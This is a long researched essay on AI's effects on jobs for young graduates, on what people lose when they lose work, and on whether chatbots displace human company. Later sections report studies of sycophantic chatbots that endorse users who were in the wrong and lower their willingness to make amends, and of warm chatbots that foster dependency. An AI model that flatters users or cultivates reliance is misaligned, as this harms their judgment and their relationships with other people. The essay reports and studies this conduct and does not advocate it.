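If firms hire fewer young people, more young people might be out of work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested this with the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official American unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared June to August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years.

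The unemployment rate among young graduates had not jumped, nor had it risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without a degree. Fairlie and Wu then added graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, whom the official rate leaves out. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but it still did not increase significantly in 2026.

Both results can be true. For every 100 people aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample in November 2022, about 57 worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations and 43 in the rest. By June 2026 there were about 51 and 47, so the total had fallen only to 98. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now waits tables counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data, although she may have lost the career she trained for. Their method is also better at detecting a sudden jump in 2026 than a slow decline that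 was well under way by 2025. Still, Fairlie and Wu would probably have noticed if AI were keeping large numbers of graduates out of work altogether.

Other studies based on household surveys have conflicting results. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes one by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who found that unemployment rose less for workers in more exposed occupations. The survey is too small to divide narrow age groups by exposure, and people who have never had a job can't be classified by occupation. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since language models arrived, the rates at which workers find and switch jobs have fallen more for those with high exposure to AI. This fits with a slowdown in hiring, which need not raise unemployment much if fewer people are also leaving their jobs.

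### Firms that actually use AI

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, but employers may not be using it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of AI use to official Danish records of pay and hours for 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, marketing and teaching. They compared people who took up chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. Two years after the release, they could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%.

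In workplaces that supported chatbot use, one in five users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output. Most users who saved time spent it on other parts of their job. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that early-career jobs in exposed Danish occupations had declined, but that firms adopting AI were not driving the decline. This seriously challenges the claim that AI caused the American gap, since the Danish pattern was similar.

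However, their data end in December 2024. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study from Denmark's central bank, follows firms for almost another year and reaches a less reassuring result. It estimates how employment at each firm that first used AI in 2023 would have developed if the firm had continued on its earlier path. Relative to firms that did not use AI, adopters' employment was 6% below that path after two years and 11% below by late 2025. In exposed occupations, it was 25% below.

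As in the American data, the firms cut hiring but did not lay more people off, wages were unaffected, and the fall was sharper among young graduates. All of the shortfall came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff. Larger adopters moved staff out of exposed occupations but kept total employment on trend.

The later end date probably explains part of the difference between the two Danish studies, because the gap in the central bank's data widened steadily. Humlum and Vestergaard also studied people who already had jobs in exposed occupations, and comparing the pay of workers who do and don't use chatbots cannot show whether firms advertised fewer jobs. But they also looked at whole workplaces and found no effect there, so the studies are not fully reconciled.

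Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the decline either. A small firm may turn to AI because it has already decided not to grow. They also found that exposed industries in Denmark have shed jobs, but that firms that adopted AI account for only about a quarter of the loss. The rest arose because these industries contain more firms that are shrinking anyway. If the same were true in the United States, much of the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations would have little to do with AI. But comparing adopters with other firms would miss the displacement that occurs when, for example, a translation agency that doesn't use AI loses work because its clients start using a chatbot.

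Norway shows little sign of a gap. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026), which covers the country's whole private sector, found that employment grew by 0.1% in the most exposed occupations and by 0.3% in the least exposed between October 2022 and February 2026. A second Norwegian study, by Facius and Iacono, found the same tendency among young workers as in the United States, but NTNU, the university that publicised it, reports that the effects were too small to be statistically significant.

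A firm can save a great deal by replacing labour with AI even if total employment doesn't fall. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found that the firms most exposed to AI replaced each dollar they had spent on labour with about three cents of spending on AI. The paper notes that total demand for workers could still rise, for example if firms need enough people to set up and maintain AI systems.

### What employers report

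Most employers don't think AI has changed how many people they employ. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%.

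*The employment impact of AI*, a December 2026 brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also finds no widespread displacement. It draws on surveys of more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers across 14 countries. According to Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*, a Serbian press report on the results, 39% of employers that used AI had increased their staff over the past year and 11% had reduced it. Only 9% of those that cut staff gave AI as the main reason, or about 1% of all employers using AI.

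This does not mean that AI creates jobs, since successful firms may be more likely both to hire and to buy new technology. Sostav's *ИИ пока не приводит к массовым увольнениям*, a Russian report on the same survey, adds that 12% of employers that did not use AI had also reduced their staff, nearly the same share as among those that did.

The few employers that had cut staff because of AI describe a pattern much like the one in the payroll data. Kurir reports that 47% of them thought early-career workers had suffered more than experienced ones, while 9% thought the opposite. Sostav reports that 38% had only stopped hiring, 28% had only laid people off, and 31% had done both. But managers can only report reductions that they noticed and attribute to AI, and they may not count a vacancy they never opened.

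### Layoffs blamed on AI

Headlines about AI and jobs often rely on counts of announced job cuts by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. The firm also records the reasons employers give. In the first half of 2026, employers cited AI more than any other reason, for 101,743 of 443,604 announced cuts, according to Financial Express' *US job cuts plunge 40%* (2026). IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026) reports that cuts blamed on AI had reached 120,136 by the end of September, about 21% of the year's cuts to that point. They therefore slowed from about 17,000 a month in the first half of the year to about 6,000 a month in the third quarter.

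These are announcements, which companies do not always carry out, and the reasons given are the employers' own. A company that overhired may prefer to blame AI. Challenger's category also seems to include firms that cut staff to free up money for AI, rather than because AI was doing the work. Fairlie and Wu quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who argues that AI has been a convenient scapegoat and was not good enough before December 2025 to do the jobs that firms were cutting. Andreessen has an interest in this view because he invests in technology companies, and employers also have an interest in the reasons they give.

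The bank Goldman Sachs attributes an estimated 208,000 American job cuts between May 2023 and October 2026 to AI, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026), which takes the figure from Yahoo Finance. That is an average of about 5,000 a month, in an economy that added 165,000 jobs in October 2026. Even if the true number were several times higher, it would be hard to see in the national figures.

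Workers displaced by AI may still lose a lot. IBTimes UK reports that a September Goldman Sachs study of past waves of automation found that workers who lost their jobs to machines often had a harder time finding new ones, and lost more earnings, than other laid-off workers. Retraining helped some of them. The study covers earlier machines, so its findings may not carry over to AI.

Call centres are one of the clearest places to look for displacement, because chatbots already do much of the same work. Goldman Sachs found that hiring there had weakened. A review by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data, employment has fallen among early-career customer service representatives since ChatGPT's launch, but has stayed fairly stable or grown among older ones. The timing is consistent with AI causing the decline, but timing alone can't rule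 out other causes.

### Why calm totals say little about full substitution

These studies suggest that AI has probably begun to reduce hiring of young people for some office jobs, though the size of the reduction is uncertain. It has not caused mass layoffs. This is some evidence of how quickly firms cut jobs when AI gains a new ability. Fairlie and Wu note that even Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he expected more displacement by now.

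Stable employment totals are much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI could do everything. They are stable partly because people who can't get one kind of job can get another. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the jobs that young people lost in exposed ones. Goldman Sachs also assumes that workers can change jobs when it forecasts that AI will displace about 9% of American workers over a decade without leaving them permanently unemployed. If AI could do everything, workers couldn't move to less exposed occupations because none would exist.

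A long period of steady employment would not show that full substitution is harmless either. Demand for human work can hold up until AI can do most or all of it, and only then collapse, as with the bookkeepers and in Korinek and Suh's model. One would therefore expect steady employment today whether or not such a collapse is coming.

The methods would also become less useful if AI displaced people in every occupation. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* detects displacement by comparing exposed occupations with less exposed ones. If AI reduced employment by 30% in all of them, the comparison would show no effect. Researchers would have to look at total employment instead, and by then many people would already have lost their jobs.

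The data also lag behind the technology. The ADP records end in June 2026 and the Danish ones in 2024 and 2025. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has more than doubled since mid-2026, so economists have mostly measured the effects of much weaker systems.

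## If people kept their income, what would they lose with their work?

Suppose a government taxed the owners of AI and paid everyone at least what they used to earn, and nobody could take the payments away. The second condition is a large political assumption. A bookkeeper who had lost her job to AI could still buy everything she bought before, but she would have no job to go to on Monday morning and no clients expecting her work. Some people would be delighted to live like this, but others would miss something that the payments don't replace. Psychologists have been trying to work out what that is since the 1930s.

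### What a job provides besides pay

Much of this research goes back to Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large employer, a textile factory, shut down during the Great Depression. *Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, first published in 1933, uses statistics, case studies and questionnaires to describe life there after the closure. The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. Their library loans fell by about half, even though the library had stopped charging. Running their households still filled the women's days, but one of them longed to return to the factory, both for the wages and because she felt that being shut up alone at home was hardly living.

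Marie Jahoda later turned these observations into a theory, which *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) describes and tests. People take jobs for the money, but a job also gives them five things they weren't looking for. It structures their time, brings them into regular contact with people outside the family, involves them in a purpose larger than their own, gives them status, and keeps them active by setting goals they would not have set themselves. Jahoda thought everyone needs these things, and that hobbies and volunteering seldom provide enough of them.

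Paul and colleagues pooled the existing studies and found that employed people reported more of all five than unemployed people. Each of the five predicted mental health separately, as did having enough money, and together the six explained 19% of the variation. That is a fair amount for a psychological theory, but it doesn't show that losing work causes the harm, because people in poor mental health may find it harder to keep a job. The villagers of Marienthal had also lost their wages as well as their work, so poverty could have caused their misery.

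### Paid work against cash alone

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that separated work from money by giving some Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh a job and others the same pay for doing almost nothing. The law there bars the refugees from formal employment. The researchers randomly assigned 83 blocks of the camps to work, 33 to cash and 33 to a control group, with five participants in each block and 745 in total.

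The workers walked around their block four times a day and recorded on picture sheets what fifteen of their neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week, for eight weeks. They earned 450 taka ($5.30) a week on average. The cash group got the same amount for answering a five-minute weekly survey, and the control group got 50 taka for the same survey.

Work raised wellbeing by 0.21 units compared with the control group, on an index that combined depression, stress, life satisfaction and four other measures. Cash raised it by 0.06, which could have been due to chance. At the start, 78% of the participants screened positive for depression, and the job reduced the likelihood of depression by about ten percentage points. Workers also did better on tests of memory and arithmetic, and a wish to please the people who had hired them is less likely to explain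 those scores than their answers about wellbeing.

After the eight weeks, the researchers unexpectedly offered the workers one more week and asked what wage they would accept. About 70% were willing to work for nothing. Most of those still chose unpaid work over being paid 200 taka, about the average participant's savings, to answer a short survey. The paper's figures for this group range from 53% to 66% of the workers.

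It is less clear which of Jahoda's five things improved wellbeing. Wellbeing did not differ between workers who received a calendar of their working days and those who learned their schedule week by week. Workers had only about half a conversation more per day than the cash group. Their sense of how valuable they were to their families did change. Men ranked themselves higher in the family when they worked and lower when they only received cash, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases. But having a job was not enough, because wellbeing fell with each day since a person had last worked.

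The setting limits what one can conclude from this result. The refugees had fled a genocide and had very little to do, and the job was unusually pleasant, with short hours and a kind employer. Hussam and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. But if the result carries over to richer places, seven or eight hours of work a week might provide much of the benefit.

There would still have to be work that needed doing. The researchers told the workers that aid organisations wanted better data on camp life, and the workers had reason to believe them. If AI could replace people in every task, a camera could count the neighbours more accurately and for less money. We can't tell from the experiment whether the job would have helped the workers as much if they had known that.

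### Why cash and retirement point another way

Trials of cash alone have found modest benefits. Hussam and colleagues cite one meta-analysis in which transfers large enough to double a household's consumption improved mental health by 0.12 standard deviations, and another that implies a much smaller effect. A large American trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the larger payments reduced stress at first, but that after the first year mental health was no better than in the comparison group.

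These trials measure what extra money does for poor people, not what happens to someone who loses a job and keeps the pay. The American recipients mostly kept working and cut their hours by only a little over an hour a week, and the refugees in the cash group had no work to lose. The results therefore don't show that money can't make up for work.

Retirement is a closer comparison, because retired people stop working and usually still have an income. If Jahoda was right, they ought to suffer much as the unemployed do. Paul and colleagues found that retired people were almost as short of the five things she said work provides as unemployed people were, though not of money. Yet *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014), which followed Germans over many years, found that unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they retired. Their days had hardly changed, since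 they were already out of work, but nobody expected them to have a job any more.

In *The need for work*, a survey of 998 Germans, students, homemakers and retired people also had less structure, contact, purpose and activity than employees, but not significantly less status. Expectations also seem to matter in Marienthal itself, where Austria began offering guaranteed jobs to the long-term unemployed in 2020. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2022) found signs that future participants felt better, more respected and more included even before their jobs started.

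Much of the harm of unemployment may therefore come from being out of work when other people think you should be working. If AI did all the work, that expectation would probably fade, and so would the shame of the refugee who lives on a handout while others support their families. This is the best reason for optimism I can find in the evidence, although it applies more to the loss of status than to the loss of purpose. Retired people have usually had a career, and many of them chose when to end it, unlike a 22-year-old who will never have one.

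### Achievement without need

Philosophers disagree about how bad it would be to keep an income but lose work. Danaher and Nyholm (2021) argue in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* that a good result is a person's achievement only if they bring it about through their own effort and skill. A doctor who passes on an AI's correct diagnosis has helped the patient but achieved little. This loss can begin long before AI fully replaces people, while the doctor still has her job and salary.

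John Danaher nevertheless thinks people should welcome the end of work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that the labour market makes work bad for most people. Employers control much of their workers' lives, pay is unequal and often insecure, and work spills over into free time. People who say they like their jobs may just be used to having no alternative.

The refugee experiment, in which people gave up money to work, is only limited evidence against Danaher, because a job of seven and a half hours a week with a kind employer has few of the faults he complains about. It is quite possible that people benefit from having something useful to do but that most jobs provide it poorly.

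Danaher worries more about what happens outside work. If AI also takes over science and the work of solving social problems, people could become passive recipients of whatever it produces. His preferred answer is a life built largely around games. He uses the philosopher Bernard Suits's broad definition, in which playing a game is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a world where effort is unnecessary even in leisure. A pill keeps people fit, so they don't need to exercise. An AI can furnish their homes to their taste, and a robot might bring up their children better than they could. Many things people plan to do once they stop working would then be pointless too, at least as means to an end.

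Bostrom replies that much of what makes life worth living was never a means to an end. People could still enjoy themselves, have rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and set goals for themselves or one another. Some purposes also require a particular person. For example, a woman who promised her father that she would tend his grave would not keep her promise by sending a robot.

### Games, craft and care

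Games keep their value most easily when machines outperform people. A helicopter can reach a summit faster than any climber, but this doesn't bother climbers, because they wanted to climb. Chess players likewise still want to play, even though computers play better. A game can provide structure, company, activity and even status, but it is less good at providing the shared purpose Jahoda described, because nobody outside the game needs anyone to win it.

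People who practise a craft would keep some of its rewards and lose others. A potter who enjoys throwing bowls can go on doing so when machines make better ones, just as millions of people already knit jumpers that they could buy for less. But a potter who was proud of supplying her village with bowls would lose that source of pride, however good her bowls are. On Danaher and Nyholm's account, this is because her skill and effort, though as great as ever, no longer add anything that people would otherwise go without.

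Care seems to offer what games lack, because somebody needs it. But doing it badly can harm the person who needs it. If a robot lifts a patient more safely, a nurse who insists on doing it herself is putting her own need to be useful ahead of the patient's safety. This objection doesn't apply to visiting a friend in hospital, because the friend wants to see that particular visitor and a more skilful one would be no substitute. Care can therefore give people a purpose that AI doesn't take away, but only as long as others go on wanting them in particular.

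### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematics is a useful test because AI is now overtaking people there, and many mathematicians could have earned more doing something else. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, about 85% of them graduate students, at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Only 9% had become more likely to stay, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*.

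In other answers, 76.5% of respondents said they felt less motivated to do research because of AI, and 59% worried about whether mathematics would still be rewarding in ten years, according to Aaj Tak, an Indian news outlet.

The survey's sample is not representative, and its organisers, who are at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describe it as an informal temperature check. They spread it through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so people who were upset about AI may have been more likely to fill it in. Nearly all the answers came before 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematical preprints (the figure is from The Indian Express' *‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’*), and opinions may have changed since.

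A reporter interviewed more than 20 mathematicians for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* and was surprised that many were optimistic. They included prominent professors, whereas the survey covered only people without a permanent job yet. Fear of unemployment probably explains part of the respondents' gloom, since Aaj Tak reports that 76.3% expected AI to make tenure-track posts harder to get. So we can't tell from the 69.9% how many would leave if their income were safe.

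The two worries are easier to tell apart in the written comments. One respondent had published papers based on proofs that AI discovered, and wrote that they were good for a CV, "but I am not proud of them", which is close to what Danaher and Nyholm predict. Another was excited to see AI answer questions they had wondered about, but missed the struggle of working on them. A third mainly wanted to learn the answers, and was fairly relaxed about AI discovering them.

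People who want knowledge can have more of it as AI improves. Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University quoted in Mint's *Zero-sum game?*, argues that shared understanding was always the real product of mathematics and that published theorems were only its residue. People would still have to understand AI's proofs for themselves, so some mathematicians expect to spend their time digesting and explaining them. One respondent doubted that anybody would pay for this on a large scale, which would not matter if incomes were guaranteed. Another thought that a job reduced to digestion would not be very pleasant, which a guaranteed income would not change.

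Chess tournaments ban computers, but mathematics has no such rule, so people who want to solve problems may find it harder to treat mathematics as a game. One respondent would have preferred never to use AI but felt forced to keep up with colleagues who did, and promised to follow any limits the whole field agreed on. A secure income would remove some of that pressure, and an agreement might remove more. But neither would stop an AI company from publishing the answer to a problem someone had spent two years on. A mathematician who had hoped to be the first to solve it would lose that chance, even if they agreed not to look at the answer.

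## Do AI companions and assistants take the place of other people?

A hospital patient may want a visit from a particular friend, but AI could affect whether people still have such friends. Some people already use chatbots as AI companions, for friendship, romance or emotional support. Many more use assistants such as ChatGPT for practical help they might once have asked a colleague or parent for.

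There are two rival hypotheses about how AI companions and assistants affect human relationships. One is that they keep people company when nobody else is around and get chores done faster, which leaves more time for friends. The other is that they displace other people, either by taking up time or by removing the need to turn to anyone else.

Each hypothesis could be true of some people. Talking to a chatbot could reduce the time a student in a hall of residence spends with others, but not the time spent by a widower who would otherwise be alone. Judging the effect of AI therefore requires knowing what people would have done without it, as well as how they feel after using it.

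### How many people use AI for company

In February 2026, 10% of American adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. Among adults under 30, about 20% use them for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds surveyed in autumn 2025 had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and Pew Research Center adds that 16% had used one for casual conversation.

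Broader questions give much higher figures. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 8% of those surveyed did so weekly, and 4% daily. Most of the people who had used AI this way had used a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT, and few had used an app designed for companionship. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an American survey in which about three-quarters of teenagers had tried an AI companion. That is hard to reconcile with Pew's 12% unless the two surveys counted very different things.

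Companionship is still a small part of what people use AI for. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. If companionship were the only use of AI that took the place of other people, the effect on society would be limited for now.

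### Does a chatbot relieve loneliness?

A chatbot can briefly relieve loneliness. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people spend 15 minutes chatting with a chatbot or a stranger, watching YouTube, or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 with the stranger. It hardly changed with YouTube and rose by about five points among people who did nothing. The groups were small, with 37 to 58 people each.

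In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a comparison group of 362 only reported how lonely they felt. The chatbot users' loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 afterwards. Over the week, loneliness fell gradually in both groups, but no faster in the chatbot group. Each conversation therefore brought some relief, but there is little sign that the relief built up from day to day.

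De Freitas and colleagues also found that a caring companion chatbot reduced loneliness by 8.7 points in one session, while a businesslike assistant built on the same model reduced it by 2.1. Most of the difference came from how much people felt heard.

Researchers at the University of British Columbia measured loneliness after two weeks instead of straight after a chat, and got a less encouraging result. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that they assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student they didn't know, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence diary entry every day. Only the students who texted each other became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot improved students' mood but reduced their loneliness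 no more than the diary did.

The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. The lead researcher, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they can give support as well as receive it. A simpler possible explanation is that a fellow first-year might become someone to have lunch with.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes another trial without lasting benefits, in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and it was less habit-forming than the word games.

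Kirk and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a friendlier chatbot makes a difference. They altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was very warm and acted as if it wanted a relationship with the user. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

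At first people found the warmer versions more engaging, by 11 points out of 100, but this lead shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Attachment to the warm versions grew, however. People who used them felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this difference widened over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Yet their emotional and social health was no better than that of people with a cold version.

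Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that they wanted the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would develop this pattern. This dependency is much milder than addiction, and they found no harm from warmth on average. But a company that judges a chatbot by users' first impressions would tend to choose a version that users later tire of and still find hard to give up.

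### Hours

AI most obviously displaces people by taking up time, which also affects people who don't use it. Suppose two friends are each free half the time, at random. They can then meet 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). If each starts using a chatbot during some of this free time and is now free only 40% of the time, they can meet 16% of the time. Each has given up a fifth of their free time, and together they have lost more than a third of their chances to meet.

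If only one of the two friends starts using the chatbot, they can meet 20% of the time, so the other friend loses a fifth of their chances to meet without changing anything. Groups lose a larger share. Four such friends can all meet about 6% of the time at first, but less than 3% once each is free only 40% of the time. Real friends make plans, so they would lose less than this, and someone who talks to a chatbot only at three in the morning doesn't reduce their friends' chances of seeing them.

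It is hard to tell from existing studies whether chatbots reduce the time people spend with others. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, by text or voice, on personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. By the end, they were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused both changes.

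The conditions that the researchers assigned at random made little difference. For example, voice reduced loneliness by 0.03 to 0.04 points compared with text, on a scale from 1 to 4. People who chose to use the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But something else, such as a break-up during the month, could have made them both lonelier and keener to talk to ChatGPT.

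Longer studies have the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Chatbots displacing time with people could explain this pattern, but so could people turning to chatbots after their friends had drifted away, because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing all at once.

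Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tried to separate the effect of chatbot use on loneliness from the effect of loneliness on chatbot use. They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times in a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When people used chatbots more for company, they later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly reduce their connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory. It gives stronger support to the idea that loneliness drives people to chatbots than to the idea that chatbots make them lonely.

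### Expectations of other people

People who see their friends as often as before may still enjoy it less after getting used to a machine that is always patient and on their side. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sycophantic AI, which flatters its users and agrees with them. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot.

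People who used the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. They spent no less time with others, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for about 40% of the difference in satisfaction.

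A fifth of a point is a small drop, and satisfaction was not one of the study's main outcomes. But a separate experiment with 592 people is consistent with that finding. After one conversation with a flattering chatbot, people expected a friend, partner or relative to take more effort to understand them, and were more inclined to think they had already talked about the problem enough.

Better AI could widen this difference in effort. Friends can't help getting tired, forgetting what they heard last week or having problems of their own, but an AI company can remove all these inconveniences from its product.

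### Practice at conflict

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how flattering advice affects people's willingness to apologise and repair friendships. They first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

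Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. The flattering reply made them 28% less willing to make amends in one experiment and 21% less in the other. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot, and the flattering version made them 10% less willing to make amends and more convinced they had been right.

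These experiments measured what people said they would do after a single conversation, not whether they later apologised. They also compared two kinds of AI, rather than AI with no AI. A chatbot that asked how the quarrel looked to the other person might well lead to more apologies than no chatbot at all, so the problem is flattery rather than AI itself.

However, participants trusted the flattering version more and were more eager to use it again. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Companies that compete for users therefore have a reason to offer flattering chatbots.

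None of these studies shows that people lose the ability to handle conflict, and such a loss would take years to appear. A teenager who takes every dispute to a chatbot that agrees with him may plausibly never learn that a friendship can survive an argument, but this is still a guess.

### Reasons to ask for help

People also get in touch because they need things from one another. Someone who calls her mother for a recipe usually hears about the rest of the family too. If an assistant supplies the recipe, she no longer has that reason to call, even though nobody meant the assistant to replace her mother.

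Zhao and colleagues ran the best test so far of whether this matters. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84% of them mainly for productivity. Software on their computers blocked more than 30 AI assistants, for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other.

Compared with the one-day group, people who went without AI for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations. This would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. They also saw others in person more often (0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported. Their working hours did not change measurably, so seeing people more often did not mean working less. Their general wellbeing did not improve.

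Of the written comments, 41.5% described better social interactions, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% worse or mixed ones. Only 7.7% explicitly mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked AI, while 18.8% described seeking out company in general and 9.2% mentioned free time or fewer distractions. So asking people for help explains at most part of the effect, and any break from a screen might produce some of it.

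People who spent the most time on ChatGPT each day benefited no more from stopping than others did, which is evidence against the idea that stopping helped simply by freeing up time. People who had had an account for longer did benefit more, perhaps because they had lost the habit of asking other people.

The trial has several weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and they reported their own loneliness. Dropout was 26% in the one-day group and 14% in the two-week group, though correcting for this gave similar results. Zhao and colleagues also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes those most attached to it. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely, but it also reported using AI less than the one-day group.

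However, the participants' friends and colleagues kept using AI. If they had stopped too, they might have called the participants more often. The trial also didn't count any benefit to the people participants called, so it could have underestimated what a whole community loses by using AI.

At work, some participants brainstormed with colleagues instead of ChatGPT. The trial didn't measure how often people consulted colleagues or mentors, so we don't know how common this was. But someone at the start of a career could lose a lot by asking AI instead of a colleague. Suppose a junior accountant asks a senior one how to treat an unusual lease. She gets an answer, and her colleague learns what she finds difficult and may think of her when a better project comes up. AI can answer faster and spare her embarrassment, but it can't recommend her for promotion to people who have never spoken to her.

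Today's assistants replace only some of the favours people do for each other. They can't carry a sofa upstairs, mind a baby or drive someone home from hospital. Under full substitution, AI and robots could do all of these, and people would see each other only if they wanted to. Good friends might keep meeting, but neighbours who know each other only because one borrows the other's ladder probably would not.

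### People with little company to lose

The case for AI companions is much stronger for people who can't easily find human company. De Freitas and colleagues point out that a chatbot can reach people in remote areas or with limited mobility, at little or no cost. Without a chatbot, a housebound person may have no one to talk to, and people who did nothing for 15 minutes in the researchers' experiment became lonelier. A chatbot may also help someone who is grieving and wants to talk about the same death every night for a year, long after friends have begun to change the subject.

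The trials provide little evidence about isolated people, because most recruited students, online survey workers or the general public. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the texting experiment, told UBC News that students have plenty of opportunities to meet others and that companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. A chatbot's failure to help first-year students is therefore weak evidence against giving one to an isolated elderly person.

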